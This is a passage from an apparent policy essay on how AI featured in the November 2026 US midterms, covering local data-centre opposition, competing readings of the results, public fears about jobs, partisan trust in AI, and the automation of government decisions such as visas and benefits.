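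The lack of an alternative may matter most as AI spreads. If a benefits office no longer has officials who could decide claims, protesters can embarrass the government, but in the short term the government can offer them only a corrected version of the same system or a long wait.

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Local opposition to data centres arises under the same conditions as the exam protest. The neighbours can see the building, they know which company wants it, and the council can refuse permission. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026 in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that such centres would raise electricity costs. Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, said the issue was dominating the election season.

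Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale notes that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centres. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer says that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also says that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favour safety rules did well, and that this has made strong legislation much more likely.

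The two readings are compatible, because an issue that didn't decide an election can still influence what the winners do. Transformer's reading is the better guide to how much voters cared, since a topic can feature in many speeches without changing many votes. WilmerHale also advises companies that may receive those subpoenas, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise them. Both accounts suggest that politicians now see more risk in siding with the AI industry than before.

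But the campaign was mostly about what AI companies do to voters, and hardly at all about who makes the government's decisions. This matches what people say they fear. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that job loss was the most common fear in every state, held by 64% overall. Four days before the election, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed building superintelligent AI. Congress could act on all of these concerns and still let departments automate decisions on visas and benefits.

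Voters also had no obvious party to reward for defending human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, although 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it. Any bill will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and Republican voters are less alarmed about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats.

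Some of that difference may depend on who is in power. In late 2024 the Rutgers researchers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation. If voters trust AI more when their own party runs the government, a president who relied heavily on AI would meet the least resistance from their own party's voters, whose support they most need.
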